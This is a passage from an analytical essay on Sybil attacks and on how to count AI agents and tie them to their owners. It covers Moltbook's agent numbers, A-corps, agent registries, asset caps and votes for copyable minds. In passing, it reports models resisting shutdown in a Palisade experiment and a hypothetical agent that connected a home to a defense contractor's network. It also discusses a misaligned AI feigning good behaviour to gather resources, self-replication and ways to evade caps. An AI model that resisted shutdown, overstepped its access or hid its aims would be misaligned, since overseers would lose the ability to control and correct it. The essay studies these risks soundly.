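Known cases may make detection look easier than it is, because groups that nobody reported probably left fewer traces in their transfers and activity. In *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms*, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied 150 groups that users had reported before an airdrop by Hop, a service for moving money between blockchains. In 83 of them, a single wallet had funded more than 80% of the others. The other 67 had no such funder, so investigators needed other signs, such as near-identical numbers of transactions. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) uses both kinds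 of evidence, first clustering wallets with similar activity and then looking for regular transfers among them.

### Giving near-copies no extra weight

A platform can avoid such accusations if it doesn't need to know who owns an account. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, propose a news feed in which near-copies of a post share its visibility, whoever wrote them. They call this clone-robust weighting. It requires a measure of the distance between posts, for instance from software that compares their meaning, and a simple version works as follows:

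1. Choose a cutoff distance and link all posts that are no farther apart than that.
2. Put posts in the same group if they have exactly the same neighbors, counting each post as its own neighbor.
3. Give every group an equal share of the feed, and divide it equally among the group's posts.
4. Do this for every cutoff from zero to a maximum $\alpha$, and average the results.

Suppose a feed has two unrelated posts, one for a new bridge and one against it, and a campaign adds 98 rewordings of the first. If every post counted equally, the campaign would get 99% of the feed. Let $\alpha$ be 1, and suppose the campaign's 99 posts all lie within 0.01 of one another and more than 1 from the opposing post. At any cutoff above 0.01, the 99 posts form one group and share half of the feed. Smaller cutoffs make up a hundredth of the range, so even if the campaign took the whole feed there, its average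 share would be at most 50.5%, however many equally close rewordings it added.

Berriaud and colleagues prove a general bound that depends on how far the rewordings spread, not on how many there are, but it also grows with the square of the number of original posts. In a feed of 1,000 posts, with all cutoffs weighted equally, the bound exceeds 100% once the rewordings lie more than one two-millionth of $\alpha$ from the original. The method may work much better in practice, but the proof doesn't establish that.

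An attacker can still gain by making the messages less alike. Berriaud and colleagues point out that the messages must be genuinely dissimilar, but AI can easily write such messages, for instance by making the same claim in the voices of a nurse, an engineer and a taxi driver. Meanwhile, 1,000 residents who report the same crack in a bridge may together get no more weight than one resident. That may be fine for a feed, where readers gain little from repetition, but not for a vote on whether to repair the bridge. Cluster matching similarly penalizes honest communities.

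### Why copying and agreement can look the same

A better measure of similarity can't remove both errors. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) defines an epistemic Sybil as a report that adds no information about the truth to the reports already received. The condition is $I(\Theta; Z \mid R)=0$, where $\Theta$ is the unknown truth, $R$ the earlier reports and $Z$ the new one.

Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be cracked or sound, and an inspector who examines it is right 70% of the time. Two inspectors report a crack. If the second copied the first, the chance of a crack is 70%. If both examined the bridge independently, it is

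$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}\approx 84.5\%.$$

The reports are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the reports has to give the same answer. The best compromise, about 77%, is off by seven percentage points in each case. Bara's theorem extends this to any accuracy between 50% and 100%.

A rule that treats agreement as copying discounts honest people who reached the same conclusion independently. If the rule instead treats different wording as a sign of independence, it counts copies that an AI was told to vary. A designer could estimate how common copying is and choose the rule that is right on average, but an attacker can then make that estimate wrong by copying more often.

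Bara had a small language model estimate fictional companies' revenue from short memos. When 32 reports came from one memo, a method that treated them as independent produced 95% ranges that contained the true revenue only 26% of the time. With 16 reports from 16 separate memos, the figure was 93%.

In another test, each set of four reports came from either one memo or four, and a program replaced their explanations with similar or different wording. A method that clustered reports by the similarity of their explanations found 1.4 more clusters on average when the wording differed, but only 0.04 more when there were four memos instead of one. At Bara's calibrated threshold, the method merged 62% of pairs from different memos when the wording was similar, and separated 85% of pairs from the same memo when it differed. No threshold brought both error rates below 84%. Bara chose the wording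 to make the test hard, and other methods might do better on ordinary text.

Reports from one source aren't always worthless repetition, since several readers of a memo can correct one another's slips. In Bara's model, if the errors of $m$ reports have a correlation of $\rho$, the reports are worth

$$\frac{m}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

independent ones. Bara's measurements imply a correlation of about 0.81, so 32 reports from one memo were worth about 1.2 independent reports. The readings added so little partly because the model tended to make the same mistakes each time it read the memo.

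### Evidence of origin

To tell copying from independent agreement, a system needs a record of which observations or documents each report is based on and which other reports its author used. It also needs an estimate of how strongly reports from a common source tend to agree. A signature from the original source, such as a measuring instrument, would make the record harder to forge.

Bara notes that even an accurate record can miss a common source. Two AI agents may read different documents but rely on the same facts or mistakes from their model's training. People also have a reason to hide common sources if independent reports count for more. Cryptographic proofs might let a journalist show that two reports come from different sources without naming them, but getting people to declare their sources truthfully is an open problem.

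A complete record of sources still wouldn't show who controls an account. Two strangers who read the same newspaper article have one piece of evidence between them, but they should get two votes if each person gets one. An engineer who inspects both ends of a bridge and reports under two names supplies two pieces of evidence, but should get only one vote.

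## How AI agents are counted and tied to their owners

Limits per AI agent are harder to define than limits per person because it is often unclear what to count as one agent. Everyone agrees on what one person is, though one vote per person is still hard to enforce.

### What counts as one agent

An AI agent consists of a model, which does the reasoning, and software that repeatedly carries out the model's decisions and feeds the results back to it. Suppose a company uses one model for two projects. Each project has ten long-running conversations, each with its own memory, and one of the twenty conversations has started 100 temporary sub-agents. The conversations and sub-agents all post on a forum through five accounts.

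| What the forum might count | Number |
|---|---|
| Models | 1 |
| Teams with a common project | 2 |
| Registered accounts | 5 |
| Conversations with their own memory | 20 |
| Running instances of the model | 120 |

A limit of ten posts a day per agent could therefore mean anything from 10 to 1,200 posts.

The Chinese company Moonshot's model Kimi K2.5 can already direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026). *How to Count AIs*, the paper that cites this example, also describes a hypothetical home user in 2030 who asks an assistant to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and works with cheap open-source agents that examine the router and nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because an agent connected the house to a defense contractor's network.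 By then the cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

Counting the machines that run agents wouldn't help, since a single conversation can move between chips in several data centers. Copying is also a matter of degree, because an operator can copy the model alone, the model with its instructions, or the whole conversation so far. Over a few years, an operator might replace an agent's model, instructions and memories one at a time, and it is unclear at what point it would become a different agent.

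Most services avoid these questions by counting accounts.

### The 1.5 million agents of Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and reported 1.5 million registered agents within days. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the original investigation of who ran them, the security company Wiz reported finding a database key in the code the site sent to every visitor. Moltbook had not set the usual access rules, so anyone with the key could read and change the entire database. The database held login tokens for 1.5 million agents and a table of just over 17,000 owners, which gives the widely quoted average of 88 agents per person.

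This average is a weak guide to how many agents each person ran. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that registering an agent took a single request without a login, and that a human then verified the agent through an email address and a post on the social network X. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human as optional. If many agents had no listed owner, they added to the count of 1.5 million agents but not to the count of 17,000 owners. The owners' table could also list one person several times under different addresses. The number of people involved could therefore be higher or lower than 17,000.

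One person may account for much of the total. Gal Nagli of Wiz had a single agent register 500,000 accounts, according to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*, while Fortune (2026) puts the number at 1 million. Without those accounts, the average would drop to about 59 agents per owner using eWeek's figure, or about 29 using Fortune's.

Later data look very different. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected profiles until March 9 and found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, 99.99% of which had only one agent. Unclaimed agents could explain much of the gap. Moltbook may also have changed its rules, since *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that one human account could at first control hundreds of agents.

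But one agent per X account doesn't mean one agent per person. In the later data, 71.1% of the X accounts had no biography or picture. Li examined 18,651 owners' accounts and found that 30.9% had no followers. Some of these people may not use X much, but others may have opened an account just to register another agent. At the average price of ten cents each, 88 verification codes for X would cost $8.80.

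Signs of shared control were fairly common among the agents that posted. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for identical posts, activity in the same ten-minute periods, numbered versions of the same name, and agents that replied to themselves. Of 27,270 agents, 13.7% showed at least one of these signs, though an agent replying to itself is weak evidence that it shares an owner with another agent. Li found that four accounts that posted within a second of one another had written 32% of all comments.

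*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that 184,909 of the 1.5 million registered agents, about 12%, had posted or commented by October 6. Even an active account did not prove that an agent existed, because a human could post under an agent's name with an ordinary web request.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem of identifying AI agents into two parts. Thin identity connects each action of an AI to a responsible human. Thick identity picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with stable and coherent goals.

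They argue that thin identity isn't enough, because owners can't supervise every decision their agents make. If a Walmart employee attacked someone and the law could punish only Walmart, the employee would have little reason to hold back. Similarly, the law should be able to impose a loss on an AI agent that pursues a harmful goal of its own, which works only if the loss falls on the right agent.

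To show why this depends on goals, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her, so the law has to tell the two apart. But the law has to treat them as one if both twins are happy as long as either succeeds, because Anna will then gladly confess to what Betty did and hand over her property so that nobody can seize it.

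By this standard, 17 copies of an assistant are one agent if none of them minds which copy helps the user, and 17 agents if each wants to be the one that helps. Arbel and colleagues see some evidence that copies act as one agent in an experiment by Palisade Research, where models that already resisted being shut down did so more often when told that no other copy existed. The effect was fairly small, and a model might react to being told this for other reasons, so the experiment doesn't settle how to count copies.

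### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Humans would own it and AIs would run it:

1. **Registration.** A person forms the A-corp, gives it some property and discloses who owns it. A public registry records the owner, a unique number and the A-corp's public key.
2. **Control.** The owner gives the matching private key to an AI manager, which can then sign contracts and spend the A-corp's money.
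3. **Delegation.** The manager issues limited permissions to other AIs. One instance may read the network settings, for example, while another may spend up to $100.
4. **Checking.** A bank or seller checks the signature against the registry and refuses any action that the permission doesn't cover.
5. **Liability.** After an accident, investigators trace the permission back to the A-corp and its owner. The victim can sue the A-corp. Its owner normally loses no more than they invested, but courts can demand more if, for instance, the owner ordered the harmful act or gave the A-corp too little money.

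Anything signed with a valid permission legally counts as the A-corp's own act, even if a sub-agent exceeded its instructions. The seller doesn't need to know how many AIs the A-corp contains or whether its manager has changed since yesterday.

Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough owners to adopt A-corps voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to ask for its credentials, and some buyers and sellers prefer not to know who they are dealing with. They therefore argue that the law should eventually require agents that act in public to use an A-corp, and require businesses to check that they do.

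### The argument from resources

The registry establishes thin identity. The argument for thick identity starts with an AI's need for money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. If the A-corp holds these resources, its manager has good reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals.

Suppose the manager is trying to book a flight to Istanbul, while another instance is instructed to book one to Copenhagen. If the manager shares full control of the money, the other instance can spend it on the Copenhagen flight, and the manager has no legal remedy. So the manager might start by letting the other instance compare taxi prices, and extend more permissions as it proves reliable. The other instance has a reason to accept this arrangement because it has no money of its own.

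Some managers will misjudge whom to trust, and their A-corps will waste money on conflicting projects until they can no longer pay for computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with coherent goals, even though nobody has designed them that way or looked inside the models.

This is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet, and parts of it are doubtful. The human owner can withdraw the profits or close the A-corp, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The manager may then have little to gain from protecting the assets, unless the owner lets it spend some of them on its own goals. The A-corp also can't lose more than it owns, which limits the threat of a fine. If it has $10,000, it has no more to lose from a $1 million judgment than from one for $10,000.

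### Objections

Arbel and colleagues argue that fines can work on AIs even if AIs lack the desires and fears that people have, because the argument depends only on behavior. They reason that an AI that adjusts its plans when a tool becomes slow or expensive can also adjust them when an action is likely to cost it money. In their online simulation, readers can watch language models respond to changing legal penalties. This supports the argument for models that know about the penalty, but a simulation may not predict what they do with real money.

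Another objection is that a misaligned AI could behave well until it has gathered enough resources to do serious harm, and an A-corp would help it gather them. The reply is that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts can monitor and seize an A-corp's assets. A legal way to grow richer would also make breaking the law less attractive, and other A-corps would want to protect the system they profit from. But seizure works only if the court acts in time, and an AI with a valid key can transfer money much faster than a judge can freeze it.

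Critics might also worry that A-corps would come to own much of the economy and leave humans with little power. Arbel and colleagues think the profits from automation will go to somebody anyway, perhaps a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds, and voters could ban them from critical industries. But these remedies depend on humans keeping their political power as their economic power shrinks, which is part of what the critics doubt.

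The article also says it will answer the worry that criminals will escape liability by switching identities, but its chapter on objections doesn't contain an answer.

### One owner with many A-corps

The closest it comes is a footnote on whether AIs would form a separate A-corp for every instance. Arbel and colleagues think they wouldn't, because each A-corp would need registration and capital, and running so many companies would be awkward. They point out that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

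AT&T gains little from having a million subsidiaries, but an owner might gain a lot from a million A-corps that each get a free quota or a vote. The footnote gives no amounts, so suppose registration costs $100 and an A-corp needs $1,000 in capital. The owner spends the fee but keeps the capital, losing only the return it could have earned elsewhere, perhaps $50 a year. Each identity therefore costs about $150 in the first year, not $1,100. That would deter someone who wants a few free trials, but hardly someone trying to swing a vote over a large sum.

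Limited liability gives owners another reason to split. If an owner puts $100,000 into one A-corp and it causes $100,000 in damage, the victim can recover everything. If the owner divides the money equally among ten A-corps and one of them causes the same damage, the victim may get only $10,000. Arbel and colleagues want courts to have little tolerance for such maneuvers, but courts have not always stopped them. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a case the article cites, a pedestrian hit by a taxi sued a man who had allegedly divided his fleet among ten corporations with two cabs each. New York's highest court ruled that this alone didn't make him personally liable.

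The best protection in the proposal is the public record of owners. A service could look up who owns each A-corp and treat A-corps with the same owner as one participant. Ordinary company registers often don't allow this. Delaware and Wyoming, for example, let people form a limited liability company without naming its owners in the filing. But even a public record can't show whether a listed owner is a nominee, and the East India Company's record of its stockholders had the same limitation.

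### Comparing ways to identify agents

Knowing who is responsible for an agent is different from knowing how many agents that party runs. The table compares A-corps with four other approaches on both points.

| Scheme | What gets an identifier | Does it prove who is responsible? | Does it show how many agents that party runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDs for AI systems | A running instance, such as one chat session | Only if the ID includes a verified owner | Only if every instance has an ID that names the same owner |
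| ERC-8004 | An entry in a blockchain registry | No | No |
| AULA | An agent, as a legal object | Yes, if the agent is registered | Only registered agents, and it depends on how copies and teams count |
| Delegated credentials | An agent's key, approved by an owner's key | Only if someone has verified the owner | No |
| A-corps | A company run by AIs | Yes, unless the owner is a nominee | No, only how many A-corps the party owns |

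Chan and colleagues proposed the first scheme in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each instance would carry an identifier with information for anyone who deals with it, such as whom to contact if it malfunctions. The company that runs the model could count a customer's sessions, but outsiders could count them only if the identifiers revealed the customer. Someone who runs an open-source model at home could leave the identifiers out.

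ERC-8004, the standard behind the agent markets where ratings were cheap to fake, has separate registries for agent identity, reputation and validation. An identity entry shows which blockchain account controls it, but one person can open any number of accounts. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI or agents and found that only two were final, though they note that many draft standards are already in use.

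In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter registry called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). It would link every registered agent to one or more identified people or companies, and software would check the agent's legal authority each time it acts. They argue that existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it.

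AULA's definition of an agent includes a copy that an agent makes of itself, which suggests that replicas would need registration too. It also includes a system of several agents acting together, so if an agent makes 99 copies and they work as a team, the definition fits each of the 100 agents and the team as a whole. The registry could have 1, 100 or 101 entries for them, depending on how it applies the definition. Blycha and colleagues also warn about unregistered agents that can replicate themselves, which no registry would count.

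With delegated credentials, an owner signs a statement that a particular agent may act for them within limits, which can include a budget or an expiry date. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* combines this with a fingerprint of the agent's model, a record of the agent's typical behavior and the agent's own key. If someone secretly swapped the model, the agent's behavior should no longer match the record. The fingerprint doesn't help with counting agents, because copies of a model have the same fingerprint no matter who runs them.

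The framework assumes that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at almost no cost. An attacker could create 1,000 owner identifiers and use each to approve one agent. All 1,000 approvals would have genuine signatures and appear to come from different owners. Basing each owner's identifier on a personhood credential would prevent this unless the attacker hired nominees. The attacker could still approve 1,000 agents under one identifier, but a service could then see that they have the same owner.

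None of these schemes can prove that only one agent is using a given key. A signature shows that the sender has access to the key, and software can copy a key as easily as it copies an agent. Locking the key in a chip wouldn't change this, because 100 agents could send their requests through the computer that contains it.

### Sybil attacks between organizations

How much an organization can learn about other agents depends on the setting in which they interact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organization governs all the agents and can control the whole system. In the second, several organizations accept common rules. In the third, agents interact on public infrastructure that nobody governs. The framework places Sybil attacks in this third setting.

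In its main example, an agent registers identities A, B, C and D to look trustworthy, and the first three report good experiences with D. Another company's agent checks D's record, finds several apparently independent endorsements and makes a deal. One party could also pose as several competitors to hide that it dominates a market. The framework treats Moltbook as some evidence that agents' operators already fabricate identities, but the Moltbook figures are as consistent with unclaimed test accounts as with deception.

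The framework suggests three controls:

- **Proof of personhood:** each human gets at most one root credential.
- **Principal binding:** each agent has a link to the human it acts for, so that others can see when several agents have the same principal.
- **Behavioral detection:** statistical tests look for groups of identities with similar records and behavior.

The first two would expose the scheme with A, B, C and D, because all four would lead back to one person. They are harder to apply to a company with 1,000 employees, any of whom could serve as the human behind an agent. Principal binding also conflicts with privacy. If everyone can see which agents belong to whom, competitors can work out what a company is buying and from whom. Labeling an owner's agents in each market with the owner's nullifier for that market would avoid much of this problem.

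Behavioral detection is likely to make more mistakes with AI agents than with people, because unrelated owners often use the same model and the same instructions. On Moltbook, agents downloaded a common checklist from the site at regular intervals and followed it. Two agents with different owners could easily post similar messages at similar times.

No single company can introduce the first two controls for a whole open network, but a company can treat unfamiliar agents as untrusted, limit how much its own agents may risk on any one of them, and automatically stop an agent that acts or spends too fast. Because an attacker can use many names, the company also needs a limit on its total exposure to unfamiliar agents. Money is easier to limit than influence. The framework cites an experiment in which one persuasive agent, using only one name, reduced the accuracy of a group debate by 10 to 40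 percentage points.

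## What copying, merging and coordination do to a cap on AI agents

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sees a case for letting AIs that might count as persons own property and make contracts.

The 2025 paper also warns that some rights could make an AI takeover easier. As a compromise, a law could let each agent own property up to a cap, such as $1 million. An operator who wanted agents to hold $50 million could get around the cap by registering 50 of them. How difficult this is depends on what the registry requires for each extra agent.

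| Requirement for each extra agent | Money needed for 49 | Cost in the first year | Cost per $1,000 above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $1 registration | $49 | $49 | 0.1 cents |
| A different verified owner, who accepts $100 | $4,900 | $4,900 | 10 cents |
| A $100,000 deposit, borrowed at 5% | $4.9 million | $245,000 | $5 |

The last row assumes that deposits don't count toward the cap and that the operator eventually gets them back. If agents earn 1% a year more than the operator could earn elsewhere, the $49 million above the cap brings in an extra $490,000 a year, twice the interest the operator gives up on the deposits. Splitting would lose money only if the deposit exceeded $200,000 per agent.

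A registry that can't distinguish a copy from someone's first agent would have to require the deposit from everyone. For a person whose only agent manages $20,000, borrowing $100,000 for the deposit would cost $5,000 a year, a quarter of that amount managed.

Hiring a nominee owner may cost the operator more than the $100 fee, because the nominee legally owns an agent with $1 million. If the law let nominees keep the money, as the 1773 Act did with East India Company stock, and one in a hundred did so, the operator would lose $490,000 on average, a hundred times the total fees. An operator who keeps the agents' private keys is safer, because a nominee would need a court's help to get the money.

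### Copying

Copying means that one controller runs many agents, which don't have to be identical programs. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes law professor Shawn Bayern's argument that anyone can give an algorithm the rights of a company by putting it in control of one. The algorithm could then form more companies and put other algorithms in control of them.

Copies also make more reliable partners than human nominees. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that if an AI's goals don't refer to itself, copying it produces a population with identical motives. Such a copy has no reason to run off with $1 million, as a human nominee might.

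Most of the defenses in earlier sections address copying. Fees and deposits make each copy more expensive, and a public record of owners lets a regulator add up what one person's agents hold. Investigators can also look for agents funded from the same account. If each agent must have a different verified owner, an operator who wants 50 agents has to recruit 49 other people, which brings back the risk that one of them will defect.

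### Merging

Agents merge when they pool their resources under the control of one agent, even though they may have different owners. Suppose 50 people each own an agent with $1 million, and the agents want to buy a $50 million power plant. If 49 of them transfer their money to the remaining agent, that agent openly exceeds the cap. But each agent could instead buy 2% of the plant and authorize the same agent to vote all the shares. That agent would then control the whole plant, though each agent would still hold only $1 million in assets.

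Proof of unique ownership doesn't help much here, because the 50 owners are real and different. A regulator has to find out who can give the orders. A rule like Nestlé's, which counts shareholders who act together as one, would cover the arrangement if someone could prove that the owners were acting together. If the permissions that A-corps issue were public, a regulator could see that 50 of them had authorized the same agent.

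The programs themselves might also merge. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, imagines a mind that is one individual on Monday, a thousand copies on Tuesday and one individual again on Wednesday, with the memories of all the copies. Under the cap, it could hold $1 billion on Tuesday but would have to give up $999 million on Wednesday. It could avoid this by staying divided, or by dividing only on days when the regulator counts agents.

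### Coordination

Agents with different owners may also act alike, without pooling anything or communicating, because they share a model or a goal. If 50 agents each decide independently whether to buy or sell $1 million of a stock, with even odds, their total purchases and sales will typically differ by about $7 million. If they all run the same model and read the same news, they may all sell at once, which would affect the price as much as a single $50 million sale.

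Proof of unique ownership doesn't address this problem because it only shows that the agents have different owners, and they do. The owners may never have heard of each other, and none of them has evaded the cap.

*Deliberative Curation* describes a similar problem in voting, where agents that share a model make correlated judgments. The protocol hides votes until the deadline to stop agents from following one another. In a simulation with moderate numbers of dishonest and faulty agents, 83% of accepted entries were good with this protection and 74% without it. But hiding votes can't make agents independent if they would have given the same answer anyway. Open participation is meant to attract a variety of models, but the protocol doesn't require that variety.

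A regulator could limit the total assets managed by any one model. Models are easier to count than agents because there are far fewer of them, but a developer could sell slightly different versions under several names. The regulator could also look for agents that behave alike, but this would mostly catch people who had bought the same popular product.

Shared goals also weaken punishment. If 50 agents each hold $1 million and care only about their common project, confiscating one agent's money costs the project 2% of its funds and leaves the other 49 agents to continue it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that penalties for such groups may have to target the group's goals or the people who created it.

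### Limits that need no count of agents

A charge on each dollar that agents hold doesn't require counting the agents. At 2% a year, an operator pays $1 million on $50 million, whether one agent holds the money or 50 do. The charge raises revenue and discourages people from giving assets to agents, but it doesn't limit anyone's share, because everyone pays the same fraction.

A ceiling on the total doesn't require counting agents either. A regulator could limit the combined holdings of all AI agents to $1 billion and sell a permit for each dollar. This would also limit how much agents with the same model or goal could hold together, even if nobody noticed the similarity. But a single operator with enough money could buy every permit. Giving each owner an equal number would prevent this at first, but the regulator would have to count owners, and the operator could hire nominees to collect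 permits.

Both limits still depend on knowing how much agents hold. An operator could keep the $50 million in their own name and do whatever an agent recommends.

A progressive charge, whose rate rises with the size of the holding, rewards splitting just as a voting cap does. Suppose the first $1 million is free and everything above it is charged at 2% a year. One agent with $50 million would pay $980,000, but 50 agents with $1 million each would pay nothing. Even after paying $245,000 in interest on the deposits, the operator would save $735,000 by splitting. To prevent this, the regulator again needs to know which agents belong to the same operator.

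### Limits on a group or on copying itself

*Deliberative Curation* limits each newcomer's influence and caps the voting weight of established agents. Both limits fail when new identities cost almost nothing. An attacker can get around the cap by spreading influence over several identities that each stay below it. The paper argues informally for both points. Its simulation used a fixed population of 100 agents, so it couldn't test what happens when an attacker keeps adding more.

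The paper recommends limiting how fast anyone can create identities, charging operators for registration and looking for suspicious patterns of behavior. A limit on creation delays the operator in the example but may not stop them. If every agent could copy itself once a year, one agent could become 64 in six years, more than enough for the $50 million. If only the original could make copies at that rate, reaching 50 agents would take 49 years, but the registry would have to know which agent was the original.

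In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom compare copying with human reproduction. They argue that if people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, society would probably restrict reproduction to keep welfare systems from going bankrupt. Parents might have to post a bond that covered each child's needs, or apply for permits under a quota, and the same rules could apply to digital minds. But a bond large enough to support an AI might be far too small to deter someone who wants to create one to hold $1 million.

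Another approach is to give a group of agents a single shared budget. In Arbel and colleagues' A-corp proposal, the AIs that run a company spend the company's money, so 17 copies have no more to spend than one. This limits the group as long as its owner doesn't form a second A-corp.

Any limit on copying also has to reach agents that nobody registered. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 report by Anthropic that AI models may be able to replicate themselves without access to a data center. Blycha and colleagues want organizations to deal only with registered agents, which would make it harder for unregistered copies to do business but wouldn't stop them from running. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run a digital mind, including private computers. They suggest an AI inspector could search a computer, report any crime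 and then erase its own memory of everything else. The owner would still have to trust the inspector, and the authorities would have to know the computer existed.

### Votes for minds that can be copied

Copying is even more rewarding when each agent gets a vote. Under the asset cap, the operator needs another $1 million to use each additional agent's full allowance, but every additional voting agent adds a vote without needing more assets to hold. If a candidate is 500 votes behind and registering a copy costs $1, one supporter can change the result by registering 501 copies for $501.

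Copying is a practical problem for anyone who thinks some AIs might deserve political rights. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could soon outnumber humans, because software can reproduce as fast as its makers can supply computers. If those minds had the same moral status as people, ordinary democratic principles would give them control of the government, including taxes and property law.

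Shulman and Bostrom then ask what we would do if humans could duplicate themselves. They expect that constitutions would change so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". One option would be to make people share their vote with their copies. If we would accept such a rule for humans, they argue, it may be acceptable for digital minds with the same ability, since the restriction would be based on that ability and not on their being made of silicon.

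In their later list of tentative propositions, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They also suggest that the law might give less political power to illegally mass-produced copies, even if they have the same moral status as other minds. This would remove much of the reason to make them.

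Making copies share one vote is unfair to those that go on to live separate lives. In Schwitzgebel's example, 200 of the thousand copies eventually leave the group for good. Each would still have only a thousandth of a vote, however different it became from the others. They could regain influence by merging with the others, but merging might be like dying for a copy that has become a separate individual.

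Giving copies a full vote after a delay creates other problems. In *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines a rich AI that makes a million duplicates just in time to register for an election. An 18-year wait seems excessive for minds that are already mature, but a seven-year wait could still cause political chaos after a few elections. Even if each AI could divide only once a year, the population could grow a thousandfold in a decade. Schwitzgebel considers designing AIs to need about as much time and as many resources to reproduce as humans do, though the AIs might find this needlessly restrictive.

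The same excerpt points to a way around a shared vote. A creator can change a copy as much or as little as they like, so possible minds range from an exact duplicate to a new child. If only duplicates had to share a vote, a creator could alter each copy slightly and claim a full vote for it. Regulating the creation of all digital minds avoids having to decide which are copies, but it restricts AIs that only want a child.

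Fractional votes don't solve the problem either. Schwitzgebel considers giving an AI 15% of a vote if there is a 15% chance that it deserves full rights. Seven such AIs would outvote one human, so anyone who can easily copy an AI could still outvote humans by making more copies. The scheme would also make an AI that does deserve full rights a second-class citizen.

*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that any being with a sense of justice and the ability to form and revise its own idea of a good life is a person, and that giving persons different standing based on how much they can feel would create a caste system. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an AI with a mind much like a human adult's, who must obey laws she has no say in. These arguments make it hard to justify denying such an AI a vote altogether. They are weaker against limits on copying, because those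 limits could apply equally to humans if humans could copy themselves.

Another objection is that the whole discussion relies too much on human categories. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* argues that Bostrom and Shulman seem to be adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world where its basic concepts won't survive. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, also notes that it may be unclear what counts as one digital mind when several instances of a program run in parallel. If so, even an honest registry with complete information might be unable to determine how many votes to hand out.

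### The case for a cap that people can evade

A cap that a determined operator can evade may still be useful. Many owners will obey it, and evading it will take some effort, leave evidence of intent and give investigators more time to find those responsible.

In the example, the deposit mostly discourages the wrong people, those slightly over the limit rather than far above it. An operator with $1.1 million needs one extra agent to get around the cap. Interest on the deposit would be $5,000 a year, or 5% of the $100,000 above the limit. The operator with $50 million pays only 0.5% of the amount above the limit.

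Evidence of intent is more useful, but only if the law limits what one person controls through agents and requires owners to declare that they aren't acting for someone else. If it only limits what each agent may hold, 50 copies with $1 million each comply, and there is nothing to prosecute. Under the per-person limit, a regulator who uncovered the scheme could confiscate the $49 million above the cap. Evasion earns $490,000 a year before costs, so a 1% annual chance of losing $49 million would make it unprofitable on average.

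Requiring separate owners could easily produce a chance that high. If each of the 49 nominees has a 1% chance of informing the authorities in a given year, independently of the others, there is a 39% chance that at least one will. A reward would raise it further. If informers received 10% of the money in their name, as LayerZero offered people who reported Sybil wallets, a nominee could earn $100,000 by exposing an operator who had paid them $100. This would deter operators much more than the fee does, but only if nominees understand what they have signed. Some of Idena's users couldn't see their own private keys, and people in that position may not know there is anything to report.

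Delay helps mainly against copies registered under one owner. If the registry accepts one new agent per owner each week, the operator needs 49 weeks to register 49 agents. Investigators with a 2% chance of noticing the scheme in any week would have a 63% chance of finding it before the operator finished. An operator with 49 nominees could register all the agents in the same week, although investigators could keep looking afterward.

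Measures against fake identities don't help when 50 unconnected people buy the same trading agent. The buyers have no extra identities to pay for and no scheme to confess, and a longer investigation would only confirm that they are 50 different people. To reduce the damage if all their agents sell at once, a regulator would need to limit the agents' combined holdings or trades.
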